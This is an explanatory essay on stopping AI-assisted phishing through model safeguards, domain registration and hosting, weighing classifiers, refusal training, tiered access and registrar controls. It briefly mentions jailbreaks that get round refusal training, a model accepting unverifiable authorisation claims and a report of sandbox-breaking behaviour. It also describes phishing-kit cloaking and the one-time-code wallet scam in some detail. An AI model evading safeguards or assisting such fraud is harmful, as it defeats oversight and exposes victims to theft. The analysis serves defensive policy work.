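# Where to stop AI-enabled misuse: at the model, the host or domain registrar, or the delivery channel

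## How an AI-assisted phishing attack is built and who can interrupt it

Phishing is fraud in which an attacker poses as a trusted organisation, such as a bank or delivery company, to obtain passwords, card numbers or other personal details. Most attacks pair a message with a website that copies the real organisation's pages. An AI system can now produce both, so phishing is a standard example of AI misuse, the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm.

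A model supplies only the words and code for a phishing attack. The attacker also needs a web address, a server to host the page, a way to reach people and a way to turn stolen details into money. Nearly all of these come from ordinary companies that could refuse or withdraw the service. People who work on the problem disagree about whether the controls belong in the model, at the sale of domains and hosting, or in the inbox and browser. Phishing is a good case for comparing these options because researchers have measured it at each point.

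### One campaign, step by step

Suppose a fraudster decides to impersonate Northway Parcels, an invented courier. The message will say that a parcel is waiting and that the recipient owes a small redelivery fee. The fee is a pretext for getting the recipient's card details.

The fraudster starts with the wording, asking a chatbot for a short, polite notice and then for the same notice in German and Japanese. The company that runs the model can see the request and the account's history. It also has several model-level controls, which are anything a developer or operator does to prevent misuse: filters on inputs and outputs, limits on access, monitoring of accounts, and refusal, where the model declines a request when someone makes it. But a real courier sends almost the same notice, so the request gives the model very little reason to refuse. And if the fraudster runs an open-weight model,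 one whose parameters anyone can download, the developer can neither monitor its use nor withdraw it.

The fraudster could go back to the chatbot for the web page but may well rent a phishing kit instead. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts. A kit has templates that imitate real sites and a channel, often an email account or a bot on the messaging service Telegram, that forwards whatever victims type. Many kits also check each visitor's network address and show a "not found" error to search engines, security companies and universities. Renting a kit takes little skill. Customers of one named Lighthouse buy weekly, monthly or permanent subscriptions through a Telegram bot, according to Axios' *Google sues China-based scam operators flooding Americans' phones* (2025).

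That inspection of visitors makes it harder to judge later whether the page is fraudulent. Krebs on Security (2025), the journalist Brian Krebs's news site, described fake postal and toll-road pages that load only on a phone. An employee who checks a complaint from an office computer may not see the page.

Next the page needs an address. A registry runs a domain ending such as .com and keeps the master list of names under it, while registrars sell those names to customers. The registrar sees the name, the payment and whatever else the same account has bought. Some kits let customers buy domains from the kit's own control panel. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *2 PhaaS 2 Furious* (2026) describes one such kit, YY Lai Yu, whose customers can register new domains through Alibaba's registration service.

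A host stores the files and can read and delete them. Many sites, honest and dishonest, also use a content delivery network, which relays traffic between visitors and the host through its own servers. An outsider who looks up the site therefore finds the network's address instead of the host's. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) documents this practice and names Cloudflare as the network most often used this way.

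The fraudster also wants a certificate, which lets the browser encrypt the connection. A certificate authority typically checks that the applicant controls the domain, but not that the applicant is a real parcel company. It can also withhold certificates for names that resemble famous ones. In a forum thread, *Domain Blacklisted*, staff of one authority, Let's Encrypt, mentioned a list of high-risk names and apologised that it had caught too many.

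If the attacker then sends the messages by email, the recipient's provider sees the sender, the text, the link and how many other people got something similar, and it can divert the message before anyone reads it. The kits Google describes instead use Apple's iMessage and RCS, the successor to ordinary text messages. Both can encrypt messages end to end, so the servers that carry them cannot easily inspect the links, and the checking has to happen on the phone. Apple and Google can still close the sending accounts, which the gangs create in bulk.

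When a recipient taps the link, the browser checks the address against a blocklist of known malicious addresses. Email systems use such lists too, as do DNS resolvers, which translate domain names into numeric addresses. If the address is on the list, the recipient gets a warning or a dead link; otherwise, the Northway page opens.

The next steps happen quickly, according to Krebs on Security. The kit copies each character as the victim types it, so the gang gets the card details even if the victim never presses "submit". An operator watching a live panel starts adding the card to an Apple or Google wallet on a phone that the gang controls, and the victim's bank sends a one-time code to confirm the new wallet. The page presents the code as confirmation of the redelivery fee. Once the victim enters it, the gang has a working copy of the card. It spends the money through sham online shops or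 at payment terminals, or sells the phone with several people's wallets loaded on it. Ford Merrill, a researcher at the security company SecAlliance, told the site that gangs were waiting seven to ten days before using the wallets, down from two or three months.

Takedown means making a malicious site unreachable, either by removing the content or by suspending the domain. It protects later visitors but not people who have already entered a card number, because the phishing kit has by then sent their details elsewhere. The bank may still be able to stop the fraud when someone tries to add the card to a digital wallet, and again at each purchase.

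| Step | Who runs the service | What that party can see | When it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the message | Model developer | The request, the reply and the account's history; nothing if an open-weight model runs on the attacker's own machine | Before the message exists |
| Build the page | Kit seller (a criminal); sometimes a model developer | The developer sees requests for page code | While the attacker is building |
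| Obtain a domain | Registrar | Name, payment, account, other purchases | At the sale, or after a report |
| | Registry | Every name under its ending | Soon after registration, or after a report |
| Put the page online | Host | Files, customer account, traffic | At upload, or after a report |
| | Content delivery network | Visitors' requests and the host's real address | At sign-up, or after a report |
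| Get a certificate | Certificate authority | The domain name and proof of control over it | Before issuing |
| Send the messages | Email provider | Sender, text, links, volume | Before delivery |
| | Apple or Google, for encrypted messages | Sending accounts; the link only on the phone itself | On arrival, or by closing accounts |
| Lead the victim to the page | Browser maker | The address, and whether a blocklist contains it | Before the page loads |
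| Collect the details and take the money | Bank | The attempt to add a card to a wallet, then each purchase | Before approving either |
| | Wallet provider | How many people's cards one phone holds | When someone adds a card |

The parties at the top of the table can act earliest but have the least evidence of fraud. A bank reviewing a wallet request from an unfamiliar phone has much more evidence but much less time to act. Some banks in Europe and Asia ask customers to log in to the bank's own app before adding a card, which removes the one-time code the scheme depends on.

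### Three kinds of phishing address

The Northway page could sit in any of three places, and the right person to call differs for each. The fraudster might buy a new name such as "northway-redelivery" with a cheap domain ending. This is a maliciously registered domain, meaning one bought for the attack. Or the fraudster might break into a florist's neglected website and add a folder to it, in which case the domain is legitimate but the site is compromised. Or the fraudster might use a free-hosting subdomain, an address that a website-building platform gives each customer under its own domain, with "northway" in front of the platform's name. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the same three types but studies only the first.

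The distinction matters because registrars and registries can only suspend a whole domain, which cuts off the website, the email and every subdomain together. ICANN, the organisation that contracts with registries and registrars for generic endings such as .com, has required them since April 2024 to act promptly when they have good evidence of phishing. (Country endings such as .uk fall outside those contracts.) ICANN's *Advisory* on the rule gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a new customer registered a domain five days ago and the only thing on it is a copy of a bank's login page. The registrar suspends the domain within two business days. In the second, the phishing page is on one franchisee's subdomain of a car dealership's site, which is three years old and also carries the company's email. The registrar leaves the domain up and asks the owner to remove the page.

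So suspension is a sound remedy only for the first kind of address. The host needs to call the florist, and the free-hosting platform can delete one customer's page without affecting the others. *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing* (Moore and Clayton, 2007) describes defenders already sorting their requests among hosts, internet providers and registrars in much the same way.

A July 2026 incident unrelated to phishing shows what can happen when a shared domain is suspended. The registry for .me suspended t.me, the domain behind Telegram's short links, and millions of links stopped working (Murphy, 2026, *Cybercrime link as t.me gets taken down*). The registry said it was complying with US sanctions, as one t.me address led to an organisation on the sanctions list, according to Domain Name Wire's *Telegram's t.me domain suspended, leading to outages* (2026). The domain later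 came back.

A registry can sometimes act against a newly registered name before anyone complains. Nominet, which runs .uk, may suspend a name in its first 30 days if it believes there is a high risk that the owner will use it for phishing, according to its *Protective hold suspensions FAQs*.

### Which steps AI has made cheaper

Writing the email is the step that AI has most clearly made cheaper. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost at under one cent for an email tailored to one person using their social media posts. Translation has also become cheap, so a gang that once needed a Japanese speaker may no longer need one.

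It is harder to say how much AI has added to page-building, because kits had already made it easy. Google estimated in its complaint against Lighthouse that customers had used the kit to create 200,000 fraudulent sites in 20 days. AI does seem to add variety. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a kit named Darcula whose AI page generator clones any website from its address, so that each fake differs from the last and detection tools that look for a known template have less to match.

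The later steps have changed less. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. Up to January 2026, they found AI being used for scam text, social media bots and general coding, but no market for AI services that set up servers or cash out stolen money. Ready-made scripts still dominated the technical work. In the following months, many forum members adopted coding assistants, and members began handing routine administration to AI agents, so these findings could soon be out of date. The forums also attract mostly small operators, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their data contain little direct evidence about professional fraud gangs.

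Attackers face some limits that better software can't remove. They have to pay the registrar's price for a domain, and their sending accounts last only until Apple or Google closes them. The wallet scheme has also depended on people. According to Merrill, gangs send only a few dozen messages at a time because an operator has to be ready to use each code before it expires, usually within minutes. An agent might be able to take over that job, but the bank would still have to approve the card.

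### False positives, coverage and displacement

Every party in the table can make mistakes, and each party's mistakes affect different people. A false positive is a legitimate request, site or message wrongly treated as malicious. In December 2024 a fan of a video game made a page about it on itch.io, a marketplace for independent games. A brand-protection company reported the page as "fraud and phishing", and the registrar disabled the entire marketplace. Techdirt's *IP Slapstick* reports that itch.io's founder said the page had already been removed, and suspected that an automated system had acted because nobody read itch.io's reply.

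Coverage is the share of malicious sites or messages that a control catches. If the fraudster sends the Northway notice to 1,000 inboxes and a filter stops 900, the filter's coverage is 90 percent, and 100 people still see the notice. For websites, timing also matters. A blocklist that adds the Northway page on the third day counts as catching it, but most of the victims may have visited on the first. A figure for site lifetime, the time a malicious site stays reachable, also means little unless the reader knows whether it was measured from registration, the first message or the first report.

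Displacement happens when attackers who are blocked in one place move to another. Citing earlier research, Nosyk and colleagues describe how spammers moved to other domain endings after the registry for China's .cn ending raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10 and placed more requirements on customers. The change solved the registry's own problem, but it may not have reduced the amount of spam people received. A model's refusal may likewise fail to prevent an attack if another model will accept the same request.

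All of these controls also burden legitimate users, even when they work as intended. A stricter model inconveniences the real courier's customer-service department, and a stricter filter may block the courier's genuine notices. Identity checks at the registrar slow down every small business that wants a website, and an extra bank login takes a minute for each customer who adds a card to a phone. Legal theorists call the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the least-cost avoider, and one school would make that party liable. Identifying it means comparing how much each party's controls would burden others, mostly people outside the fraud, for the same amount of harm prevented.

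## The case for stopping misuse at the model

People who favour model-level controls argue first that these could stop a fraud before any message is sent or page goes online. If one chatbot writes all the wording and code for the Northway Parcels campaign, its operator could stop the whole campaign by refusing once. Otherwise, the fraudster can send the same notice by email, text message and social media, and can buy another domain when a registrar suspends the first. Each new channel or domain brings in another company that has to spot the fraud for itself.

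The case for stopping misuse at the model is stronger where later defences are weaker. Many companies can block a phishing scam before the victim loses money, but fewer can stop an attacker from using a newly discovered software flaw against a hospital that runs the software. The case is also stronger when the harm could be catastrophic, because defenders can't wait until after a first attack to learn how to block the next one.

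In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) make a conditional case for restricting models. They accept that restricting a model may hinder legitimate users more than criminals, and they try to work out when it is still worth doing. The answer depends partly on which control a developer uses.

### How the controls work

Refusal training changes the model itself. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it on harmful requests paired with refusals, and on similar-looking but harmless requests paired with useful answers. The developer also grades the model's own replies and trains it to produce more of the kind that score well. This produces a strong tendency rather than a fixed rule, so people look for unusual wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get round it. The model also cannot verify who is asking. Anthropic reported that its Claude model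 Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than its Opus 5 did.

A classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that reads the request, the reply or both, and can cut the exchange off. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company builds one. Staff write rules about what to block and what to allow, prepare training examples from the rules, train the classifier, and check that it still catches dangerous requests. They also decide how cautious to make it. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are very probably harmless, and calls these the safety margin. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, that margin included nearly all of biology. Anthropic launched with a crude classifier because waiting for a precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August, a rewritten classifier cut biology blocks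 by about 85%.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. OpenAI, for example, removed violent and sexual pictures from the data for its image generator DALL-E 2. Once people can download a model, this control is harder to undo than a safety filter. Anderljung and Hazell point out that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, another image generator, could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. To teach a model something it had never seen, they would have to train it further. But developers can't remove the knowledge needed for phishing this way, because a model that has read ordinary delivery notices can write a false one.

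When customers must apply for access to sensitive capabilities, the developer doesn't have to rely on their word alone. It checks who they are before turning those capabilities on, as a bank does with new account holders, and can compare their names with lists of known scammers.

Account monitoring lets a developer assess many requests together. A single request for a redelivery notice doesn't show whether the person asking is a courier or a scammer. An account that requests the notice in six languages, then similar notices from a bank and a tax office, and then a page that collects card numbers is much less likely to belong to a courier. The developer can see this pattern only if it keeps records. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page states that the company stores users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Some business customers have an arrangement under which Anthropic stores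 none of their data, which they can keep until the company finishes a system that runs the checks on data held in the customer's own infrastructure.

*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) divides capability controls into changes to the training data, changes to the model's internal workings, and safeguards around the finished model. It recommends using all three together because each fails in a different way. For instance, removing data that teaches a harmful skill may not help if the model can assemble that skill from harmless parts.

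### One model under two names

Anthropic's release of 9 November 2026 combines most of these controls. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

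Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that classifiers check every request to Fable, along with the files and web pages the model reads for the user. If a request looks like offensive hacking, an older and less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user sees a notice. Flagged biology questions go to Opus 5. (API customers have to set up this switching themselves.) A student whose innocent question is flagged therefore gets a weaker answer instead of none. In biology and two other areas, Anthropic charges for requests that it blocks before the model produces anything, so that people have to pay to probe the filter repeatedly. Users blocked by mistake also pay, though Anthropic picked those areas because mistaken blocks are rarest there.

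The filters have become less intrusive. At the June launch, they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the protection just as robust. The drop alone doesn't show how many of the requests that now get through are harmless, so other tests are needed to support the claim about protection.

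Anthropic also provides access to Mythos in more than one way. Its Cyber Verification Program has offered three levels of access since October. Companies outside the programme that have an enterprise subscription can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for weaknesses. Anthropic restricts what these companies can do with the model more than who can use it.

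OpenAI also vets security researchers before giving them its less restricted models, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The article describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get an earlier version of Mythos. Under tiered access, a private company decides which defenders get the best tools, and a small security firm may wait longer than a large one. Counts of blocked requests would not measure this drawback.

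The provider of a hosted model can also shut it off entirely. Days after the June launch, Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the US government's orders. No registrar or email provider could stop a category of misuse that completely, but the suspension also cut off every legitimate customer until access returned.

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. They should block phishing that delivers malicious software. Fraud that involves no malicious software is outside their scope, although Anthropic adds that separate classifiers cover some of the excluded topics. The Northway notice asks for a card number and installs nothing, so the best-publicised safeguards on one of the most capable models available would not stop it. Stopping it would depend on refusal training, account monitoring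 and perhaps another classifier.

A sensible reason for concentrating on other things is that refusing a request does little good when the attacker can easily get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find. It is more willing to let the model look for flaws that those models could find too, because defenders can then fix them. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks likewise gives the lowest grade to one that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools. Almost any model can write a fake parcel notice, so by this standard refusing to write one hardly hinders a fraudster.

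### When a restriction is worth its cost

Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into stages they call the Misuse Chain: someone acquires the capabilities, the misuse causes harm, and other people respond. A chatbot's refusal acts at the first stage by withholding capabilities. A registrar's refusal to sell a domain also acts at this stage, which includes the non-AI resources an attacker needs. A spam filter reduces harm at the second stage, and refunds and prosecutions are part of the third.

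By default, they prefer to intervene at the later stages, where defenders know more. Someone who asks a model for the most effective ways to hack a network may be a criminal or a member of the network's own security staff. By the time of a break-in, defenders can tell which. Societies mostly deal with crime this way, punishing it afterward instead of restricting everything that criminals might use.

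In their view, three things can outweigh this preference. The first is that later defences don't work well enough. States try to limit who can get nuclear weapons because shooting down missiles is difficult and threatening to retaliate is dangerous. The second is the size of the harm, either in absolute terms or compared with the legitimate benefits. DeepNude, an app that removed people's clothing in photographs, had so little legitimate value that making it useless would have been no loss. The third is a restriction that leaves ordinary use mostly unaffected. For example, invisible marks that let others trace a text or picture to the model that made it barely affect honest users, and they help everyone trying to stop misuse at later stages.

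They also give a formula, which multiplies two ratios:

*Value ratio* = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

*Targetedness ratio* = (% of misuses caught ÷ % of uses wrongly blocked) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a wrongly blocked use)

If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than the value it destroys. (Their verbal definition has the targetedness ratio upside down. In the printed equation a more accurate filter scores higher, as it should.)

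Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests to a hypothetical chatbot is for phishing. Each phishing request that succeeds costs victims $100 on average, and each legitimate request is worth 50 cents to the person who makes it. The value ratio is 1/10,000 × 100/0.50, or 0.02, so legitimate use is worth fifty times the harm from phishing. A filter catches 80% of the phishing requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others, which gives a targetedness ratio of 80. Assuming for now that every blocked request is lost, whoever made it, the filter is warranted because 0.02 × 80 = 1.6, meaning it prevents 1.6 times as much harm as the legitimate value it blocks.

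The same sum in dollars, for every 10,000 requests, shows how little room there is for error:

| Filter | Harm prevented | Legitimate value lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of phishing, wrongly blocks 1% of other requests | $80 | $50 | 1.6 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly blocks 2% | $80 | $100 | 0.8 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly blocks 1%, but half the blocked attackers get what they need elsewhere | $40 | $50 | 0.8 |

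The filter does more harm than good if it wrongly blocks one more request in every hundred, or if a moderate share of misusers move elsewhere, which open-weight models make easy. Its harms equal its benefits at a false-positive rate of 1.6%.

Handing blocked requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, reduces the loss to legitimate users. If such a user gets half the usual value from the weaker model's answer, the loss falls from $50 to $25 and the result doubles to 3.2. But the attacker gets the weaker model too. That hardly matters if the attacker wants a software exploit that the weaker model can't produce. If the attacker wants a courier notice, though, the weaker model will write a good one, so the filter won't prevent the misuse.

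Very large harms, by contrast, can justify blocking many legitimate requests. Suppose that in some area of science, one request in a billion leads to a disaster costing $1 billion, and legitimate requests are still worth 50 cents each. The value ratio is now 2. A filter that caught 80% of the dangerous requests but blocked every legitimate one would still prevent 1.6 times as much harm as the value it gave up. These numbers are also invented, but they help explain why Anthropic was willing to launch Fable 5 with nearly all of biology blocked, and why the same policy would be absurd for business correspondence.

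I would be more comfortable with the formula if anyone knew what to put into it.

A developer can count blocked requests, but it can't easily count the phishing it missed, and it can do little more than guess the average value of a legitimate request. Anderljung and Hazell say researchers still need to produce empirical estimates of this trade-off. The formula also leaves out two drawbacks of intervening that they mention: the cost of building the filter and the loss of privacy when a company stores and reads people's requests.

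### Toxins and phishing emails

Some critics reject the whole approach. *AI safety is not a model property*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares building a model that no one can misuse to building a computer that no one can use for bad things. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replied that they had made several important points and some incorrect ones. O'Keefe thinks it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model itself, while other measures belong in the surrounding system or the setting where people use the model. Finding the best place takes skill and careful thought, and blanket statements that exclude either option don't help.

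This claim is modest and hard to disagree with. It implies that some misuse should be stopped at the model, but it doesn't settle which. Anderljung and Hazell's case studies go further, because they apply one framework to very different misuses.

Anderljung and Hazell's most alarming case is a drug-discovery program called MegaSyn. In 2021 two researchers reversed its scoring so that it favoured toxic molecules. Within a few hours, on a 2015 laptop, the program listed more than 40,000, some with a higher predicted lethality than the nerve agent VX. Protecting the public from a chemical attack already under way is very difficult, so intervening at later stages offers little protection. Anderljung and Hazell would put such programs behind an online service that withholds highly toxic results, keeps a log, and lets researchers with a good reason apply for more access.

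Even here, they think controls on the model probably matter less than controls on physical supplies, such as requiring companies that make chemicals to order to screen those orders. The researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software, so a determined group could build its own version. Restricting access would still reduce the number of people able to carry out an attack, which has some value when a single success could kill many people. The same reduction is worth much less against phishing, because each remaining attacker can send thousands of messages.

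Anderljung and Hazell have serious doubts about their own remedy for spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to a particular person. Fraudulent and honest messages read alike, as with the Northway notice, so a developer who tried to prevent fraudulent ones could noticeably interfere with honest ones. Motivated attackers could also train a model further until it wrote the fraudulent messages anyway.

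They would still keep some controls at the model. If people can reach an advanced model only through its developer's service, the developer can log suspicious requests and investigate or restrict accounts that repeatedly produce text suited to phishing. This seems the most promising model-level control for a case like Northway, since it relies on a pattern of behaviour and not on the wording of one polite notice. It works only on attackers who stay with a hosted model and don't spread their requests over many accounts.

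Marking or recognising AI-written text looked less promising at the time. An OpenAI detector from 2023 caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and an attacker could remove a hidden mark by having another model paraphrase the message. A more basic problem has grown since then, because AI authorship is weaker evidence of fraud now that more honest businesses write their emails with AI.

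Anderljung and Hazell conclude that the most effective measures against spear phishing may be those that limit its harm. Their example is a filter that detects when a sender's address closely resembles one in the recipient's contacts. This filter works equally well whether a person or a model wrote the message.

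## The case for stopping it at domain registration and hosting

A registrar can refuse to sell the Northway domain without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the notice. Far fewer people reach a page once its domain is on blocklists, so fraudsters use each domain briefly and then buy another. AI has made the notices almost free to write, but fraudsters still have to get domains, and each purchase gives a company another chance to refuse them.

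People who favour this approach treat fraud as a business with suppliers. *The Internet's Continuous Crime Problem*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, places domain registration at the start of the supply chain, because someone must register a domain before a phishing site goes live. Attackers can avoid this step by using hacked sites or free-hosting subdomains, but they usually buy a domain. *Phishing Landscape 2026* (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026) estimates that in recent years attackers bought about three quarters of all phishing domains specifically for phishing.

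The argument also depends on a few companies selling most of the misused domains, and for one type of fraud they do. Munny, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure Patterns in Toll Scam Domains*, analysed 67,907 domains from fake road-toll messages that the State of Oklahoma had verified as scams. A single registrar had sold 72.9% of the domains, and 86.9% had one of five little-known endings.

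### How many new domains attackers buy

In *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market*, Interisle (2026), a consulting firm that has published phishing counts for years, tried to measure this demand across a whole market. It checked the 85 million domains that customers registered under generic top-level domains in 2025 against eight blocklists and some published lists from known criminal campaigns. By 18 May 2026, 8.5 million of them, or 10%, had appeared on at least one list. Interisle judged that attackers had registered about 98% of these themselves, based mainly on how new each domain was when a list added it, telltale words such as brand names, and signs of a bulk purchase.

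Besides phishing, this 10% includes malware, investment scams, fake shops and many domains that a blocklist operator considered risky without recording why.

Interisle's higher estimate of 20% depends on two adjustments. Some attackers leave a domain unused for months because security systems trust older names more, so Interisle expected that by the end of 2026, blocklists would include 10.1 million of the domains registered in 2025. Blocklists also miss some domains. Researchers at ICANN had found that for every three listed domains, two unlisted ones appeared to come from the same batch. Increasing 10.1 million by two-thirds gives 16.8 million, or 20% of the year's registrations.

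The adjustments may overlap, since the lists presumably add some of a batch's unlisted domains later. Applying the two-thirds to the original 8.5 million gives about 17%. Interisle's own searches under four domain endings found between 38% and 63% more domains, but it had chosen three of the four because their figures looked odd. The 10% is a count and doesn't depend on these estimates.

The number of phishing domains found depends on the choice of lists. For November 2025, Interisle found 299,369, while the NetBeacon Institute, which uses fewer sources, found 28,076. Interisle's sponsors were the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), the Coalition for Online Accountability, DomainTools, Meta, Spamhaus and SURBL. APWG, Spamhaus and SURBL also supply some of the blocklists, so they have an interest in a study that treats a listing as good evidence. Interisle says the sponsors did not influence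 the analysis, and anyone with the same lists can repeat it.

| Registrar | New generic domains, 2025 | Blocklisted and judged malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynadot | 4.9 million | 1,029,000 | 21.0% |
| Gname | 2.5 million | 998,000 | 40.2% |
| NameCheap | 10.2 million | 817,000 | 8.0% |
| NameSilo | 3.0 million | 621,000 | 20.5% |
| GoDaddy | 12.4 million | 587,000 | 4.7% |
| NiceNIC | 180,000 | 158,000 | 87.6% |

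Dynadot, Gname, NameCheap, NameSilo and GoDaddy together sold half of the blocklisted domains, which partly reflects their size, since they also sold about 39% of all new generic domains. NiceNIC has a far worse record but sold only 2% of the malicious domains. The eight registrars at which more than half of new domains were malicious together sold only about 14% of the malicious domains. ICANN could close all eight and most of the supply would remain, so cutting it substantially would require the large registrars to change how they sell.

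A broader Interisle report followed on 20 October. APWG, Meta, DomainTools, Spamhaus and SURBL sponsored this report too, along with two anti-spam groups, CAUCE and M3AAWG. Interisle's *Cybercrime Supply Chain Studies* (2026) puts the number of reported malware, phishing and spam attacks at more than 30 million, 17% more than a year earlier, with phishing up 56%. The attacks used nearly 24 million domains, and Interisle classed 11 million as bulk purchases. *Neue gTLDs stellen 15 Prozent der Domains* (2026), an article in the German trade newsletter Domain Brief, explains that "bulk" means one registrar sold the domains within minutes of each other. Interisle has no customer records, so it can't confirm that a single buyer was behind each batch.

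Some registrars may make a little money from criminals, while others may find it cheaper to tolerate them than to keep them out. Registries often discount the first year in the hope that customers will renew at full price, but criminals hardly ever renew. Under .bond, an ending attackers have relied on heavily, customers renewed only about one domain in 200 in 2025. Criminals do, however, buy in volume and keep coming back. Interisle infers that many of their payments clear, because a registrar can get a refund from the registry if it deletes a domain soon after selling it, and registrars would do this much more often if most of these buyers used stolen cards.

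### What registrars and hosts can do

The mildest control is to check a customer's contact details. Nosyk and colleagues tested these checks by trying to open accounts with faulty details at 31 registrars. All 31 rejected an email address with no @ sign, and 26 sent a confirmation message to a real address. Only six checked that a phone number worked, and seven objected to a postal code with digits missing. A fraudster with a disposable email account and a temporary phone number would pass all of these checks. The registry for Denmark's .dk goes much further and verifies the customer's identity.

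Registrars can also make it harder to buy in bulk. Many offer an API, which lets a customer's software search for and buy domains automatically. Twelve of the 31 registrars let software register domains, and four let it open accounts. Many discounts are limited to one domain per customer, but software that can open accounts can get around the limit by opening a new one for each purchase. Interisle wants registrars to verify the identity of anyone who buys in bulk.

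That proposal is well aimed, because Interisle estimates that 88% of the blocklisted 2025 domains were bought in batches of at least ten, with no more than ten minutes between purchases. But honest customers buy in batches too. The ICANN researchers found batch patterns in at least 16% of new generic domains in early 2025. Comparing this with Interisle's count suggests that about half of batch-bought domains were malicious, although the two groups define a batch differently. That share would justify asking bulk buyers for identification, but not refusing them all. Attackers could respond by spreading their purchases over several days.

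Registrars can screen a name before selling it. Nosyk and colleagues put "facebook-login-page" and "office365-my-account" into registrars' shopping carts without paying for them. Two registrars refused the names. Another registrar's suggestion tool recommended facebook-login-page.company for "a secure and official login page for Facebook users". None of the registrars reacted to a string of 20 random characters, which is closer to what bulk buyers often register. A screen for brand names would catch a fake Northway address only if somebody had added Northway to the list.

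Registries for .eu, .nl and .be use machine learning to flag suspicious registrations instead of relying on a list of words. Munny and colleagues tried something similar with the toll-scam domains, using only registration records to predict which ones would be suspended, and their program was right 80.4% of the time. But every domain in the data was a scam, so the test can't show how many honest customers such a program would block.

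When one domain turns out to be malicious, the registrar can look at what else the same customer bought. In one of Interisle's case studies, someone bought 442 .pink domains through the registrar Chengdu West to phish Telegram users. Each name began with "teleg", followed by four random letters. The blocklists contained only 77 of them, but the registrar could see the whole order, which would have made the rest easy to recognise. Several months later, only 34 of the 442 were out of action.

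Interisle found the same neglect on a larger scale under .loan, which grew from about 7,000 domains in January 2024 to 132,000 in September 2025. Most of the new names consisted only of digits, and much of the sequence from 00001.loan to 99999.loan was in use. Interisle attributes at least 100,000 of them to FUNNULL, a criminal content delivery network that serves investment scammers in Southeast Asia. Blocklists had listed 76,892 .loan domains, and about 7% of those disappeared from the system within their first year. Interisle linked nearly 32,000 more to the listed ones by seller, timing, hosting and naming pattern, and none of these had disappeared.

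Companies that offer free hosting on subdomains can use versions of the same controls. Interisle recommends that they block automated sign-ups and limit how many accounts one customer can open. They can't use price to deter misuse because the service is free, but unlike registrars, they can inspect the pages they host.

M3AAWG, a working group of email and security companies, quotes its adviser Laurin Weissinger on the aim of registration checks, which is to create obstacles that legitimate customers can handle easily and criminals can't. A phone check and an identity document are a one-time nuisance for a person who buys one domain, but a recurring expense for someone who needs 500 new names a week under 500 false identities.

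### What draws phishers to a registrar

*INFERMAL*, an ICANN-funded study by Nosyk and colleagues, is the most systematic attempt to find out which of these controls matter. The researchers traced 534,000 phishing addresses, reported by three feeds between August 2023 and January 2024, to 108,000 domains. To exclude most hacked sites, they kept only domains that were less than 90 days old when reported and that a registrar or registry suspended within the following month. They also excluded domains if they lacked price data for the registrar. This left 14,474 malicious domains from 31 registrars, under 165 domain endings.

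They then collected 73 features of the registrars and endings, including prices, payment methods, free extras, identity rules and the speed of suspension. They merged similar features, kept the 14 most relevant, and ran a regression on 1,066 pairs of registrar and ending, such as NameSilo and .top. The regression estimates how the number of malicious domains differs between pairs that differ in one feature and are alike in the other 13. If a feature's coefficient is *b*, one more unit of that feature multiplies the expected number of malicious domains by e^*b*. The coefficient for discounts is 0.40 per dollar, so a pair with a discount one dollar larger should have about 49% more malicious domains than an otherwise similar pair (e^0.40 ≈ 1.49).

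| Feature of the registrar or ending | Malicious domains compared with similar pairs |
|---|---|
| Software can register domains or open accounts | 401% more |
| Free web hosting | 88% more |
| Discount larger by $1 | 49% more |
| Accepts cryptocurrency | 30% more |
| Price lower by $1 | 6.6% more |
| Slower suspension | Almost no difference |
| Strict restrictions on who can register | 63% fewer |
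| Checks email or phone before the sale | 70% fewer |
| Accepts bank transfers | 74% fewer |
| Free security certificates | 81% fewer |

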